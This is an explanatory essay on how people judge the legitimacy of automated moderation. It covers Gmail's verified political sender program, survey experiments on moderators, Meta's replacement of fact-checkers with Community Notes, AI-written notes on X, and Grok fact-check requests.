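- The sender must be a candidate, party or other political committee with tax-exempt status under section 527, and must register with a federal, state, local or tribal election authority.
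- Campaign Verify, a nonpartisan non-profit, must confirm the committee's identity and its domain.
- The committee must use both SPF and DKIM.
- Its spam rate must average less than 0.3% over 14 days.

Google can suspend a committee for seven days or expel it permanently. CaptainDNS adds that a committee can't share its sending address with other senders, but Google has apparently since dropped or clarified that condition (Spam Resource, 2026).

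It is unclear how much filtering the program lets committees avoid. Many headlines said that they could now bypass the spam filter. In *Gmail Verified Sender Program*, written for the Democratic software company NGP VAN, Cocito (2026) says that they can't, and that Google will still weigh reputation and complaints. But Mailgun's *Verified, not invited* points out that under Google's rules, committees that lose their place return to "standard" filtering. Those in the program must therefore get some other treatment, which Google doesn't explain.

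The 0.3% limit on spam complaints already applied to everybody, and it is easier to meet when the filter sends much of a committee's email to spam. According to CaptainDNS, the rate covers only messages that reached the inboxes of active users. Suppose a committee sends 100,000 emails and the filter puts 60,000 of them in spam. If 100 of the other 40,000 recipients complain, the rate is 0.25% and the committee qualifies. Suppose the program then delivers all 100,000, and the extra 60,000 go to less interested people. If 0.5% of them, or 300, complain, the rate rises to 0.4% and the committee exceeds the limit. This also weakens the RNC's argument in court that its spam rate was within the limits, because filtering unpopular emails into spam prevents people from complaining about them.

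Mailgun, which sells email services, argues that the program also protects Google. Before the program, when a campaign complained, Google could only say that its software used many signals. Now it can point to a published limit and to the number of recipients who pressed the button.

Early predictions of who would gain didn't divide strictly by party. A spokesman for the Republicans' House campaign committee called the program "a real chance to fix it", the Inquirer reports. Some Democrats hoped to benefit more, because their party has generally been better at raising money online. Kenneth Pennington, a Democratic strategist, thought Google was giving in to a false story about bias. State and local committees gained access they hadn't had in 2022. Advocacy groups with 501(c)(3) or 501(c)(4) status still don't qualify, however political their work.

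People who don't want the emails are the most likely to be worse off, because they will have to unsubscribe or complain more often. Some may also lose money. The newsletter data4democracy describes "spam PACs", political committees that raise small sums, disproportionately from elderly people, and spend much of the money on more fundraising. The spam folder helped protect some of their donors, and verification won't necessarily keep these emails out of the inbox, because a spam PAC can be a properly registered committee.

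Amanda Elliott, a Republican strategist, told the Times that the program might finally show whether Republican emails go to spam because of the party or because of "a subpar email program". The program could show this if researchers were able to compare complaint rates for verified committees from both parties. Google has those rates, but Postmaster Tools shows a domain's rates only to someone who has verified that domain.

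## Experiments on who should remove social media posts

The Gmail dispute didn't show what ordinary users think of the filter, but social media researchers have asked users directly. They typically show people a post and a decision about it, and vary who supposedly made the decision. If people rate an algorithm lower than a human for the same decision on the same post, the post can't explain the difference.

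### Nine posts and four decision-makers

Pan and colleagues adapted Gibson's questions about courts to Facebook. They started with 58 real posts that might break Facebook's rules on hate speech, misinformation or inciting violence, and asked 56 people whether each should be removed. They then used a score of how much people disagreed about each post to choose nine that divided opinion, three of each kind.

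The main survey had 93 participants, all US Facebook users who did small paid tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Liberals, conservatives and independents each made up about a third. Every participant judged four posts, one for each decision-maker:

- a contractor whom Facebook employed and trained
- an algorithm that Facebook's engineers had built and trained on examples of posts that broke the rules
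- a jury of six randomly chosen Facebook users, who received training and discussed the post by video until they all agreed
- a panel of six experts in content moderation, human rights and digital rights, who also discussed it until they all agreed

Participants first said whether they thought the post should come down. They were then told whether Facebook had removed it or left it up, and who had made the decision. The researchers had chosen the outcome at random. Finally, participants rated five statements about the decision-maker from 1 to 5: they were satisfied with how it had handled the case, it could be trusted, it could be fair and impartial, Facebook should keep using it, and it should be the authority on such decisions. The sum of the ratings, from 5 to 25, measured perceived legitimacy. Participants did not learn that the decisions were invented until the end.

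### What agreement was worth

Outcome alignment, or agreement with the decision, mattered most. Each step up its five levels added 1.87 points to the legitimacy score. Compared with the average of the four decision-makers, the expert panel scored 1.14 points higher, the jury 0.55 lower, and the algorithm 0.68 lower, so the contractor was almost exactly average.

The table uses these coefficients to approximate scores for a liberal woman, the model's reference case. It treats the middle level of alignment as neutral and leaves out some small interactions that weren't significant.

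| Decision-maker | She strongly disagrees with the outcome | She is neutral | She strongly agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 15.1 | 18.9 | 22.6 |
| Contractor | 14.1 | 17.8 | 21.5 |
| Jury of users | 13.4 | 17.2 | 20.9 |
| Algorithm | 13.3 | 17.0 | 20.8 |

Going from strong disagreement to strong agreement raises the score by about 7.5 points, while replacing the algorithm with the experts raises it by 1.8, roughly as much as one step of agreement. An algorithm that does what a person wants therefore scores well above an expert panel that doesn't.

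The experts' lead over the algorithm and the jury was statistically significant, but the contractor's lead over the algorithm was not, so the experiment doesn't show that people prefer any human to a machine. The jury's result surprised the researchers, who had expected it to do best because it was democratic and independent of Facebook. Participants worried that jurors would impose their own opinions (30%) or had not been properly vetted (26%).

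One of the five statements was about satisfaction with the decision itself, so agreement would be expected to raise the score. But on the other four statements combined, agreement still raised the score by about 5 points out of a possible 16, compared with about 1.5 for having experts decide instead of an algorithm. One unwelcome decision made people less willing to say that Facebook should keep using the decision-maker. In Gibson's terms, such a decision should have reduced only specific support, but it seems to have reduced diffuse support too.

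The choice of posts probably exaggerates how much agreeing with a decision matters compared with who made it. Pan and colleagues picked posts that divided people and assigned the outcomes at random, so many participants saw decisions they strongly opposed. Most of what a platform removes is less divisive. Nearly everyone wants a fake bank advertisement removed, for example, so differences in agreement could explain very little in that case. The descriptions of the decision-makers were also only two sentences long, while the posts were real and some were inflammatory.

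Users disagree about divisive posts, though, so a platform can't solve the problem just by doing what users want. *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* asked 2,564 people whether they would remove posts that denied election results, the Holocaust or climate change, or that opposed vaccination. Republicans were less willing than Democrats to remove such posts, so an algorithm that removed them all would gain legitimacy with Democrats and lose it with Republicans.

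### Impartial but not trusted

At the end of the survey, Pan and colleagues asked participants to compare the four decision-makers. The algorithm was the most fair and impartial according to 51% of participants, while 28% chose the experts. But 34% trusted the algorithm least, almost as many as the 35% who trusted the contractor least.

People who considered the algorithm the most impartial mostly said that it has no beliefs or agenda of its own, or that it decides by logic, data and rules. Those who trusted it least said that it lacks human understanding or performs badly. These answers are compatible, because a moderator can be neutral between left and right and still fail to recognise a joke. Tyler treats neutrality and trust as separate parts of procedural fairness, and here the algorithm did well on neutrality and badly on trust.

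People also disagreed with each other, and 30% trusted the algorithm most. They often attached conditions to their support, such as that Facebook had built it fairly or that people could appeal to a human.

The 51% needs some caution, however, because when participants rated each decision-maker separately, the algorithm scored slightly below average on being fair and impartial. Asking people to choose between a machine and three kinds of human may remind them that machines have no political loyalties.

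### Telling people to assume they disagree

By Gibson's test, an institution is legitimate if people accept its right to decide even when they dislike the result. Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) applied this test in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*. They surveyed 3,000 Americans in July and August 2023 and told them to suppose they disagreed with the decision. The decision was whether to label content "harmfully misleading", which is milder than removing it.

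Each person rated 20 possible decision-makers, using five questions adapted from Pan and colleagues and a scale from 1 to 7. The lay juries in this table had three members who needed no qualifications, and none of the juries or expert panels discussed the content:

| Decision-maker | Average legitimacy |
|---|---|
| Experts in the subject, such as health professionals | 4.17 |
| Professional fact-checkers | 4.14 |
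| Journalists | 3.72 |
| Politically balanced jury | 3.61 |
| Nationally representative jury | 3.45 |
| Jury of the platform's users | 3.15 |
| Computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| Head of the company | 2.79 |
| Coin flip | 2.78 |

The algorithm scored only about 0.2 points higher than a coin flip. The algorithm's critics in the Facebook study said roughly that algorithms are impartial but use no information about the post, which is also true of a coin.

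Lay juries scored much higher when they had 30 members instead of three, when jurors had to pass a test of news knowledge and reasoning, and when they could discuss the content. A nationally representative jury with all of these features scored 4.21, level with subject experts who didn't confer. Increasing the jury from 30 to 3,000 members made no further difference.

Republicans rated experts lower than Democrats did. Republicans also rated the best lay juries above experts who could discuss the content, while Democrats preferred the experts. The two parties gave similar ratings to the group that contained the algorithm, the coin and the company head, so suspicion of the algorithm doesn't seem to be partisan.

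The decision-maker seems to matter more here than it did on Facebook. With both scales converted to 0–100, the first study's model gives experts a score of about 51 and the algorithm about 41 when someone strongly disagrees with the outcome. The equivalent scores in the larger survey are 53 and 33, so the wider gap comes mostly from the algorithm's lower score.

Differences in design may explain the algorithm's lower score. Martel and colleagues asked participants to compare pairs of descriptions, without showing them any posts or actual decisions. The algorithm's description was nearly empty. It listed size, qualifications and discussion as "not applicable" and didn't indicate how accurate the algorithm was. People saw a lay jury as more legitimate when they learned that its members had passed a test. The same might be true of an algorithm, but nobody told participants that this one had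 passed a test. The survey is good evidence that Americans distrust an unexplained algorithm in this role, but only weak evidence of how they would view one with a published record.

### Appeals and feedback

*Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation* describes a preregistered experiment (the plan was recorded before data collection) with 304 TikTok users in Indonesia and 303 in Pakistan. The posts were morally, emotionally or politically charged. The decision-maker was an algorithm, a human moderator, a government agency or a civil society organisation, and the decision either could or could not be challenged.

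Outcome alignment again had the most consistent effect in both countries. Who made the decision and whether users could challenge it had limited direct effects, with marginal benefits only in Indonesia. This extends support for the Facebook result to two morally conservative countries whose politics are very different from America's. The limited effect of the decision-maker is notable because users there might have had reason to care a great deal whether the government or the company decided. In *Content moderation, platform governance, and legitimacy*, an Oxford thesis on TikTok in the same two countries, Liu describes governments as politicising moderation while TikTok presents it as apolitical.

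Perceived legitimacy was highest when an algorithm made a decision that people could appeal and that they agreed with. When they disagreed with such a decision, perceived legitimacy fell significantly. We would expect the opposite, since appeals exist for people who dislike a decision. Perhaps the offer of an appeal reminds people that the algorithm could be wrong, which matters little to those who are happy with the result. Or perhaps people expect the appeal to change nothing. Participants were also judging other people's posts, so an appeal was of no practical use to them.

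The chance of redress made no significant difference in the UK welfare survey either. But these experiments only described a right of appeal, so no participant used it and won.

Giving people a say in how the software works may do more. *When AI moderates online content* compared moderation by AI, by humans and by both together. It found that people trusted AI as much as humans, though their trust depended on which ideas about machines came to mind. Letting users give feedback to the system raised their trust. This feedback is closer to what Tyler means by voice, which people exercise before a decision.

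### Clear and ambiguous posts

The theory of objective and subjective tasks predicts that people will accept an algorithm more readily for removing swearing than for removing hate speech, because a filter can find swear words from a list but recognising hate speech often takes knowledge of context. Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Common sense or censorship*, with 2,870 people in the US, the Netherlands and Portugal in April 2020.

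Each participant saw a post containing either profanity or hate speech, and then a notice that a moderator had removed it. The hate speech targeted Mexicans in the American version, Brazilians in the Portuguese and foreigners in the Dutch. The moderator was either a human employee (John, Joost or Pedro) or an algorithm called ModerHate. The notice either gave no specific reason, linked to the site's guidelines, or specified that the post contained profanity or hate speech.

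People thought it fairer to remove hate speech than profanity, by 1.24 points on a seven-point scale in the US, 1.13 in the Netherlands and 0.80 in Portugal. But they rated the algorithm and the human about equally on fairness, legitimacy and trust for both kinds of post. Participants who agreed with a post rated its removal as less fair and the moderator as less legitimate. So people's view of the content again mattered more than who removed it, this time in a sample 30 times the size of the Facebook study's.

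Explanations had mixed effects:

| Perceived transparency (1 to 7) | No specific reason | Link to guidelines | Specific reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4.90 | 5.00 | 5.26 |
| Human | 4.66 | 5.02 | 5.33 |

When the moderator gave no reason for removing a post, people considered the algorithm more transparent than the human. Perhaps they assumed that the algorithm was following a rule, while the human's decision could have depended on his mood. Giving a specific reason made either moderator seem more transparent but no fairer. Linking to the guidelines made the algorithm's decisions seem less fair than giving no reason, possibly because people had to find the rule themselves.

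The experiment was a weaker test of the theory than it looks, because the researchers chose posts that people could easily tell apart as profane or hateful. Neither moderator faced a hard case, and both judged the posts correctly. Facebook funded the work through an unrestricted gift but had no part in the design or the reporting.

In *Shall AI moderators be made visible?* (2022), Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues varied how clear the violation was. They built a small social network for sharing pictures of food, populated it with bots, and told nearly 400 participants that they were testing a new site. Over two days, participants saw one bot harass another in a comment that was either plainly abusive or ambiguous. They were told that other users had moderated the comment or that an AI had, or they weren't told who had.

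People trusted the AI's decisions less than those of other users and thought the system less accountable, especially when the comment was ambiguous. According to Cornell University's account of the study on Newswise, people questioned the AI more only in the ambiguous cases and trusted all three sources about equally when the harassment was clear. They still considered the AI as fair and objective as the others, much as people in the Facebook study who doubted the algorithm's understanding could still call it impartial.

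Each of the six groups had only about 65 people, so somebody should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it heavily. But it was more realistic than a questionnaire, and it explains why Gonçalves and colleagues found so little difference. Hate speech is more serious than swearing, but blatant hate speech is no harder to judge. A politically charged post can also be easy to judge if it contains an explicit death threat.

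### Bystanders and people who lose out

All these participants were bystanders who had neither written nor reported the posts. Bystanders are a sensible sample for measuring public support, because most users never have a dispute with a moderator. But Michigan's claimants showed that a verdict looks different to the person accused, and someone who loses an account with 10 years of family photos may care about little except getting it back.

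Bystanders in the experiments also knew more than real ones do, because they usually saw the post and learned what had happened to it. On an actual platform, most people who would have objected to a removal never find out about it. Outcome alignment can affect bystanders' views only when they hear about a removal, often from the post's author, who isn't a neutral source.

Most evidence on how people judge decisions about themselves comes from other fields. *For Me or Against Me?* compared favourable and unfavourable decisions made by an AI system or a human resources manager. Fairness ratings for the two did not differ significantly when the decision was favourable. An unfavourable decision lowered the manager's rating by 1.84 points but the AI's by only about 0.9, so people who received one rated the AI as fairer.

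The survey of 3,000 Americans would suggest the reverse. Rejected applicants may suspect a manager of disliking them personally and assume software has no such feelings. I'm not sure this would apply to social media, where people who distrust the company may suspect it of building its politics into the software. In the Facebook study, 16% of participants raised that worry about the algorithm.

### Language models as moderators

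The algorithms in the older experiments are now out of date. Participants in 2020 probably imagined a filter that matched keywords and missed sarcasm, and they were often right. Language models can consider context and give reasons for a particular decision. *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025) reports that platforms have begun to use them. In January 2025, Meta announced that language models would give a second opinion on some content. In August 2025, TikTok said it would lay off moderators in favour of AI.

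Some recent studies measure how AI models judge posts, but not whether people accept those judgments. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty when reasoning about content* (2025) gave 1,854 US adults and six reasoning models the same pairs of posts, along with a policy like X's, and asked which post was more likely to break it. People and models responded similarly to how hard the choice was. *The Gray Area* (2026) used five years of moderation records from 24 Reddit communities to find cases that human moderators had disputed among themselves. Language models matched the moderators' decisions in these cases more consistently when the moderators had removed something than when they had approved it. How well they matched also depended on the community and on how complex the text was.

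When experienced moderators disagree about a comment, as in these disputed cases, a model can't be "accurate" without taking one moderator's side. Huang (2024), in *Content Moderation by LLM*, argues on similar grounds that accuracy is a misleading target because it ignores the difference between easy and hard cases, and that platforms should aim for legitimacy. Accuracy still seems a reasonable aim for easy cases such as scams, where few people would be satisfied by a long explanation of why the moderator left the post up.

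Barnoy (2026), in *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, showed 863 registered users real comments from an American publisher's site that the site's AI and its professional moderators had already assessed. The comments involved violence, hate speech, personal attacks, sexual content or the exposure of private information. Users would have published about two-thirds of them. Their 8,588 decisions were closer to the AI's than to the professionals', and the differences were concentrated in certain categories, especially hate speech, and in certain comments.

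The comparison isn't exact, because the AI chose only whether to publish a comment before review or hold it for review. The professionals made the final decision, so the AI could be more lenient. Still, if agreeing with decisions makes people see them as legitimate as strongly as the experiments suggest, these users might have been happier with the AI's decisions than with the professionals'. Barnoy didn't ask them whom they would want in charge. Many might have chosen the professionals anyway, since people in surveys usually choose by job title, without seeing the decisions each candidate would make.

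## Meta's fact-checkers and the move to Community Notes

Americans in the jury survey rated professional fact-checkers among the most legitimate judges of misleading content. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had relied on such fact-checkers since 2016. In January 2025 it announced that it would drop them in the United States and let users write and approve the corrections. It also ended the penalties that followed a fact-checker's verdict, and many complaints about the fact-checkers were really about those penalties.

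### From a claim to a label

Meta still uses fact-checkers outside the US. Suppose a man in Poland posts a photograph of ballot papers in a skip and writes that officials threw away votes. According to Meta's *How fact-checking works*, the process goes roughly like this:

1. Software looks for signs of misinformation, such as users reporting the post as false or commenting that they don't believe it. Meta may show the post lower in people's feeds before anyone has checked it.
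2. An independent fact-checking organisation picks the post from those Meta has found, or comes across it on its own. It might call the election office or trace the photograph.
3. The fact-checker rates the post.
4. Meta adds a notice to the post, warns people who are about to share it, and tells those who already have.
5. Software looks for copies of the post and treats them the same way.

The rating determines how far Meta reduces the post's reach:

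| Rating | Notice on the post | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| False or Altered | Yes | Much lower |
| Partly False | Yes | Somewhat lower |
| Missing Context | Yes | Meta stops recommending it |
| Satire or True | No | Unchanged |

Accounts that repeatedly share content rated False or Altered lose reach too, and temporarily can't advertise or earn money on the platform. But Meta (2024) says it doesn't delete a post just because a fact-checker has rated it. PolitiFact, one of the American partners, says each organisation used its own editorial standards to choose which claims to check.

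People therefore made the main judgment, but software acted both before and after them. When Meta reduced a suspicious post's reach in step 1, it relied on the software's output alone. Reducing a post's reach is also closer to hiding it than to labelling it.

Automation matters most in copying verdicts. Instagram's *Reducing the distribution of false information* describes image-matching software that finds and labels identical posts on all of Meta's platforms. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, reports that 49.34 million items in the EU received a fact-checking label in 2025, far more than fact-checkers could have read. Mistaken ratings spread just as efficiently, so Meta generally copies labels only to posts that are identical or nearly so. A small change in wording can make a false claim true. For example, it may be false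 that officials threw away votes but may well be true that they threw away unused ballot papers. As a result, a rumour goes unlabelled when people retell it in their own words.

### Why Meta ended it in the United States

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced the change on 7 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office. He said the system now produced "too many mistakes and too much censorship" (Hammer, 2025, *Meta ends fact-checking program on Facebook and Instagram*). Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, argued that experts have biases like anyone else, and that these had affected which claims they checked and how.

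Kaplan's argument about selection is harder to answer than a complaint about errors, because a fact-checker could be right every time and still favour one party by mostly checking the other. But as with Gmail's spam filter, unequal treatment wouldn't prove bias, since one party might share more falsehoods.

The best-known error concerns the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. In February 2021 Facebook said it would remove claims that the virus was man-made. It stopped doing so in May, when scientists and the US government were taking a laboratory origin more seriously. The origin of the virus was unsettled then and still is. But Facebook removed the posts under its own COVID-19 rules, not because of a fact-checker's rating. Fact-checkers had also been too confident. PolitiFact withdrew a 2020 article rejecting a claim that the virus was man-made, because scientists had come to dispute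 the point more widely. People often confused "man-made" with "leaked from a laboratory", although a natural virus can also escape from a laboratory.

The episode supports the critics' case against calling unsettled claims false, but it is weak evidence about the accuracy of millions of other labels.

Fact-checkers reply that they never censored anyone. Derechos Digitales (2025), a Latin American digital rights group, points out that Meta, not the fact-checkers, decided whether to remove posts or punish accounts. LatamChequea (2026), a network of 47 fact-checking organisations in the region, says its members rate posts and the platform decides what to do about them.

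That is true, but it only partly answers the complaint, because fact-checkers knew that a post rated "false" would lose much of its audience. The point still weakens Meta's case for dropping the fact-checkers. If Meta thought lowering a post's reach was censorship, it could have kept the labels and stopped lowering reach. Instead, it changed both the judges and the penalty, so nobody can tell from the American experience whether people had objected to the judges or to the penalty.

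### How the Community Notes algorithm works

Meta's replacement follows Community Notes on X, which began in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as not helpful (0), somewhat helpful (0.5) or helpful (1). A simple average would let the larger political side decide every case. X's algorithm instead treats each rating as a sum of four terms, as *Community Notes by X* explains:

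predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The overall average is the same for every rating. People who rate most notes generously have higher leniency. The last term is large and positive when a note suits the rater's side and negative when it suits the other side. The approval that remains after these adjustments counts as the note's helpfulness.

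The software infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, without data on how they vote in elections, and gives similar numbers to people who tend to like the same notes. It looks for the values of all the terms that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty on large values so that a few enthusiastic ratings can't produce a high score.

Suppose 100 people rate two notes. Eighty of them have a viewpoint of −1 and 20 have a viewpoint of +1. The overall average is 0.4, nobody is unusually lenient, and the penalty is left out to keep the sums simple:

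| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from the 80 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Average rating from the 20 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average rating from all 100 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Note's viewpoint | −0.45 | 0.05 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.15 | 0.45 |

For Note A, the model predicts 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.45 = 1.0 for the larger group and 0.4 + 0.15 − 0.45 = 0.1 for the smaller one. The two notes are equally popular overall, but most of Note A's popularity comes from its viewpoint.

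X's main model has long required a helpfulness score of at least 0.40, so Note B would appear under the post and Note A would not. A note that has appeared can disappear if its score falls below about 0.39. X also applies other models and filters. One of them, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, holds back notes whose early ratings are sharply split, even if most are positive. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on the programme at X, write in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that in practice a note also needs about ten ratings. Xataka On reported that Meta started from X's open-source algorithm but said it might adjust it.

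The algorithm measures agreement and cannot check facts. Note A could be entirely accurate. If a post claimed that vaccines cause autism and one group of raters believed it, a correct note might never appear. Mündges, who defends professional fact-checking, calls this a veto for partisans.

Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97% of published notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. Requiring both sides to agree seems to produce few false positives and many false negatives, which is roughly what someone worried about censorship would choose.

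Community Notes mostly publishes verdicts that people on both sides already like, and avoids disputes by publishing nothing on the rest. This may explain much of the system's appeal, given how much agreement mattered in the Facebook experiment.

### Do people trust notes more than expert labels?

The evidence that people trust Community Notes more than they trust experts, a claim its supporters often make, is weaker than it sounds. Miller and colleagues cite research by Drolsbach and colleagues, who found that notes increased trust compared with generic misinformation flags. But only the notes explained what was wrong with the post, which could account for the difference. People might have as much trust in a fact-checker who put a two-sentence explanation under the post.

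In the jury experiments, lay juries matched the experts only when they were large, qualified and able to confer, so the experiments don't show a general preference for ordinary users either.

People can also heed labels from fact-checkers they distrust. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, describes an experiment by Cameron Martel and David Rand in which more than 14,000 Americans saw true and false headlines. Half of the participants saw warning labels on the false ones. The labels reduced belief in the false headlines by nearly 28% and willingness to share them by about 25%. Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, the labels still reduced willingness to share by more than 16%.

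People may go along with a label without seeing the fact-checkers as very legitimate. Perhaps they think the label might be right this time, or don't want friends to see them sharing something with a warning on it. But the participants were answering a survey and had no followers to please, so someone who has posted the same story for years might react differently.

Notes also affect behaviour. In two studies of X that Miller and colleagues cite, reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. These figures don't show whether notes work better than expert labels, because the headline experiment measured something different. The reductions also depend on a note appearing while people are still sharing the post.

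### Notes that never appear or come late

Most notes never appear. R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours light regulation, analysed 423,915 notes on X from September 2025 to March 2026 and found that fewer than one in ten had been approved for display. Raters had rejected only about 4% of the notes people wrote, while 79.5% were still waiting for a decision. Some of those had too few ratings, and others had many ratings, but only from one side.

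Among notes that got a decision, the median wait was about six hours and the slowest tenth took 45 hours or more. Even six hours is late for a post that gets most of its views on the first afternoon. LatamChequea (2025) reports an average of 14 days for a note on X. A few very late notes can't fully explain the difference, because the average in R Street's data was still under a day. The 14-day figure may come from older notes, or it may count from when the post went up instead of when someone wrote the note.

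Meta's version started slowly. In September 2025 the company said it had published only 6% of the notes written by then, according to Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes*. A year later it reported more than 50,000 notes and 1.4 million contributors in the US, and said more than 200 million people there had seen a note in July 2026.

Mündges compares those 50,000 notes with the 49 million labelled items in the EU. The comparison exaggerates a real gap, because the European figure counts every labelled copy of a post. He says the main reason for the gap is that each copy needs a new note, which isn't quite right. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, raters can agree to extend a note to identical or nearly identical posts in the same app, but they have to be asked first, whereas a fact-checker's label spreads to copies automatically.

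Only 3% of the content that the news agency AFP had debunked also received a note on Instagram, according to Begeek's *Meta veut remplacer le fact-checking par les Community Notes* (2026). Geography may explain some of the gap, because AFP works in many countries and notes appear only in the US.

### Notes written by AI

Language models might solve the shortage of good, quick notes. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both people and AI should write notes but only people should rate them. X adopted this arrangement and admitted its first AI writer in September 2025. In *World's First AI Community Note*, nathanpmyoung, an early developer, reported that his team's notes had more than 700,000 views in three weeks.

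Eight AI accounts were writing 5–10% of the notes visible each day, according to an early count in the Columbia Journalism Review. By the first three weeks of May 2026, eight accounts were writing 50.3%, according to Indicator, which described the people behind the bots as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. But DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, reports that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme.

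Miller and colleagues describe X's writer, which accounted for 52% of the notes that appeared in June 2026:

1. It collects posts on which users have requested a note, or under which they have asked X's chatbot, Grok, whether the post is true.
2. A model predicts which of these posts are likely to end up with an approved note, and the writer skips most of the rest.
3. Versions of Grok research the post and draft notes, or decline to write one.
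4. Other models reject drafts that seem unlikely to win approval, or whose sources don't support them.
5. Volunteers rate what is left, just as they rate notes by people.
6. If the early ratings are bad, the writer deletes its own note, sometimes after only three or four ratings.

X bases the number of notes an AI writer can submit each day on its record. The limit is 50 if the writer's approved notes outnumber its rejected ones by 10% of its total notes, and 500 if the margin is 20%.

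Raters seem content with AI-written notes, even though the rating form identifies them as AI-written. In R Street Institute's data, 18.0% of AI notes appeared, compared with 8.9% of notes by people. For notes on politics, where resistance is usually expected to be strongest, the figures were 15.8% and 5.7%. When raters disliked a note, they were less likely to call it biased if AI had written it. Their most common complaint about AI notes was that the post didn't need a note, for example because it was a joke.

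AI writers can choose posts where agreement looks likely, so these figures don't show that AI writes better notes about the same posts. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field test of a single AI writer, found the opposite order, with 13.1% of the AI's notes appearing against 18.0% of the human notes in the sample. But the AI submitted its notes later, so they collected fewer ratings, which the algorithm penalises. The two kinds of note had similar average helpfulness scores.

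Volunteers from both sides regularly approve political corrections that they know a machine wrote. This is some of the best evidence against a general aversion to AI judgment on politics. But approving a proposal they could reject is more limited than accepting an AI's verdict, and these people volunteered for the job. Other readers see the note under a post and may assume a person wrote it, because the AI label is on a separate details page.

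People also have less control than it sounds, because raters can only choose among the notes they are shown. X's software increasingly determines which posts get a note and how the note makes its case. In June, no person had proposed a note for 42% of the posts with an approved one. X's AI writer also learns from past ratings which notes people approve of. This should make its notes clearer and less partisan, but because people can approve of inaccurate notes, it could also make the writer good at sounding fair when it is wrong. The study of vaccine notes can't rule this out because it predates AI writers.

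X has taken some precautions. Its AI note writer uses the same public interface and faces the same limits as everyone else's, and the writer's code is open for inspection. People who distrust X might still object that the company now drafts half the corrections on its own platform.

### Where the programmes stood in late 2026

Miller and colleagues found that by September 2026, about 86% more notes were appearing on X each day than before AI started writing them. People still write many notes. In June, 30% of posts with an approved note had no AI proposal, and human writers often did well on fast-moving topics.

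Meta has fully launched Community Notes only in the US. A note there doesn't reduce a post's reach, and the post's author can ask for other contributors to review the note. Politicians' posts can receive notes, but advertisements can't. Under the old programme, Meta rejected advertisements containing claims that fact-checkers had rated false.

On 9 September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. Bell (2026) writes in *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* that the company has suggested its work with fact-checkers there could end. Meta gave no date for this, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America*, and fact-checking continues for now. LatamChequea wants notes to supplement fact-checkers, not replace them. Begeek reports that the Oversight Board, which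 Meta set up to review its content decisions, also thinks the two should work together.

Combining fact-checkers with Community Notes would make sense, because fact-checkers can settle claims that raters will never agree on, and notes can cover posts that no fact-checker has time for. Mündges complains that Meta hasn't said what test result would persuade it to keep the fact-checkers. Meta isn't showing the notes to the public during the test, so it can learn how many notes contributors write and approve, but not whether anyone else believes them.

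## Grok and other chatbots as fact-checkers

Anyone on X who doubts a post can reply to it, tag Grok and ask "is this true?" instead of waiting for a Community Note. Grok answers in the same thread, usually within minutes. Perplexity, an AI search company, has a similar bot there. These users are seeking out a machine's verdict even on politics, where people are usually expected to resist one. Their requests show that they want an answer, but not whether people believe it, which researchers have mostly studied in experiments.

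### Who asks, and about what

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language requests to the two bots for fact-checks between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the bots and were mostly about politics, economics and current events. According to Indicator, "is this true?" was the most common message Grok received in its first six months on X.

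People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the opposite was true of Perplexity. Users from both parties were more likely to ask about posts written by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. So Republicans who choose Grok can't count on getting favourable verdicts.

Some people who tagged Grok weren't looking for information. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, studied 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026, and a language model classified 24.4% of them as rhetorical or as containing no question. Someone who tags Grok under a rival's post may already be sure that the post is false and want Grok to embarrass its author by saying so. Renault and colleagues excluded only about 5% of answers as humorous, so their total may include many requests of this kind.

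Most users also seem to ask Grok questions only rarely. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, found that 76.8% of the users in their data had prompted it only once. That figure probably overstates how rarely people ask, because the data are a random sample of Grok's replies from spring 2025, and someone who had asked ten questions might appear only once. The sample also dates from Grok's first three months on X, when many people were trying it out.

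Outside X, only a minority of people get news from chatbots. In August 2026, 15% of US adults said they did so at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, and 65% said they never did (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). Only 1% preferred chatbots to other sources of news. Among those who ever got news this way, 57% said they came across inaccurate information at least sometimes, so people evidently use chatbots for news without thinking them reliable.

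### Grok beside Community Notes

Wack and Warren looked up what Community Notes had done about the posts in their study. Bobek and colleagues made a similar comparison with the 2025 data and are the source of the figure for views below.

| | Grok | Community Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with an answer or a visible note | At least 83% | 3.3% |
| Median wait, once someone had asked Grok | 59 seconds | 7.3 hours |
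| Audience | A median of 44 views per reply | Anyone who sees the post |
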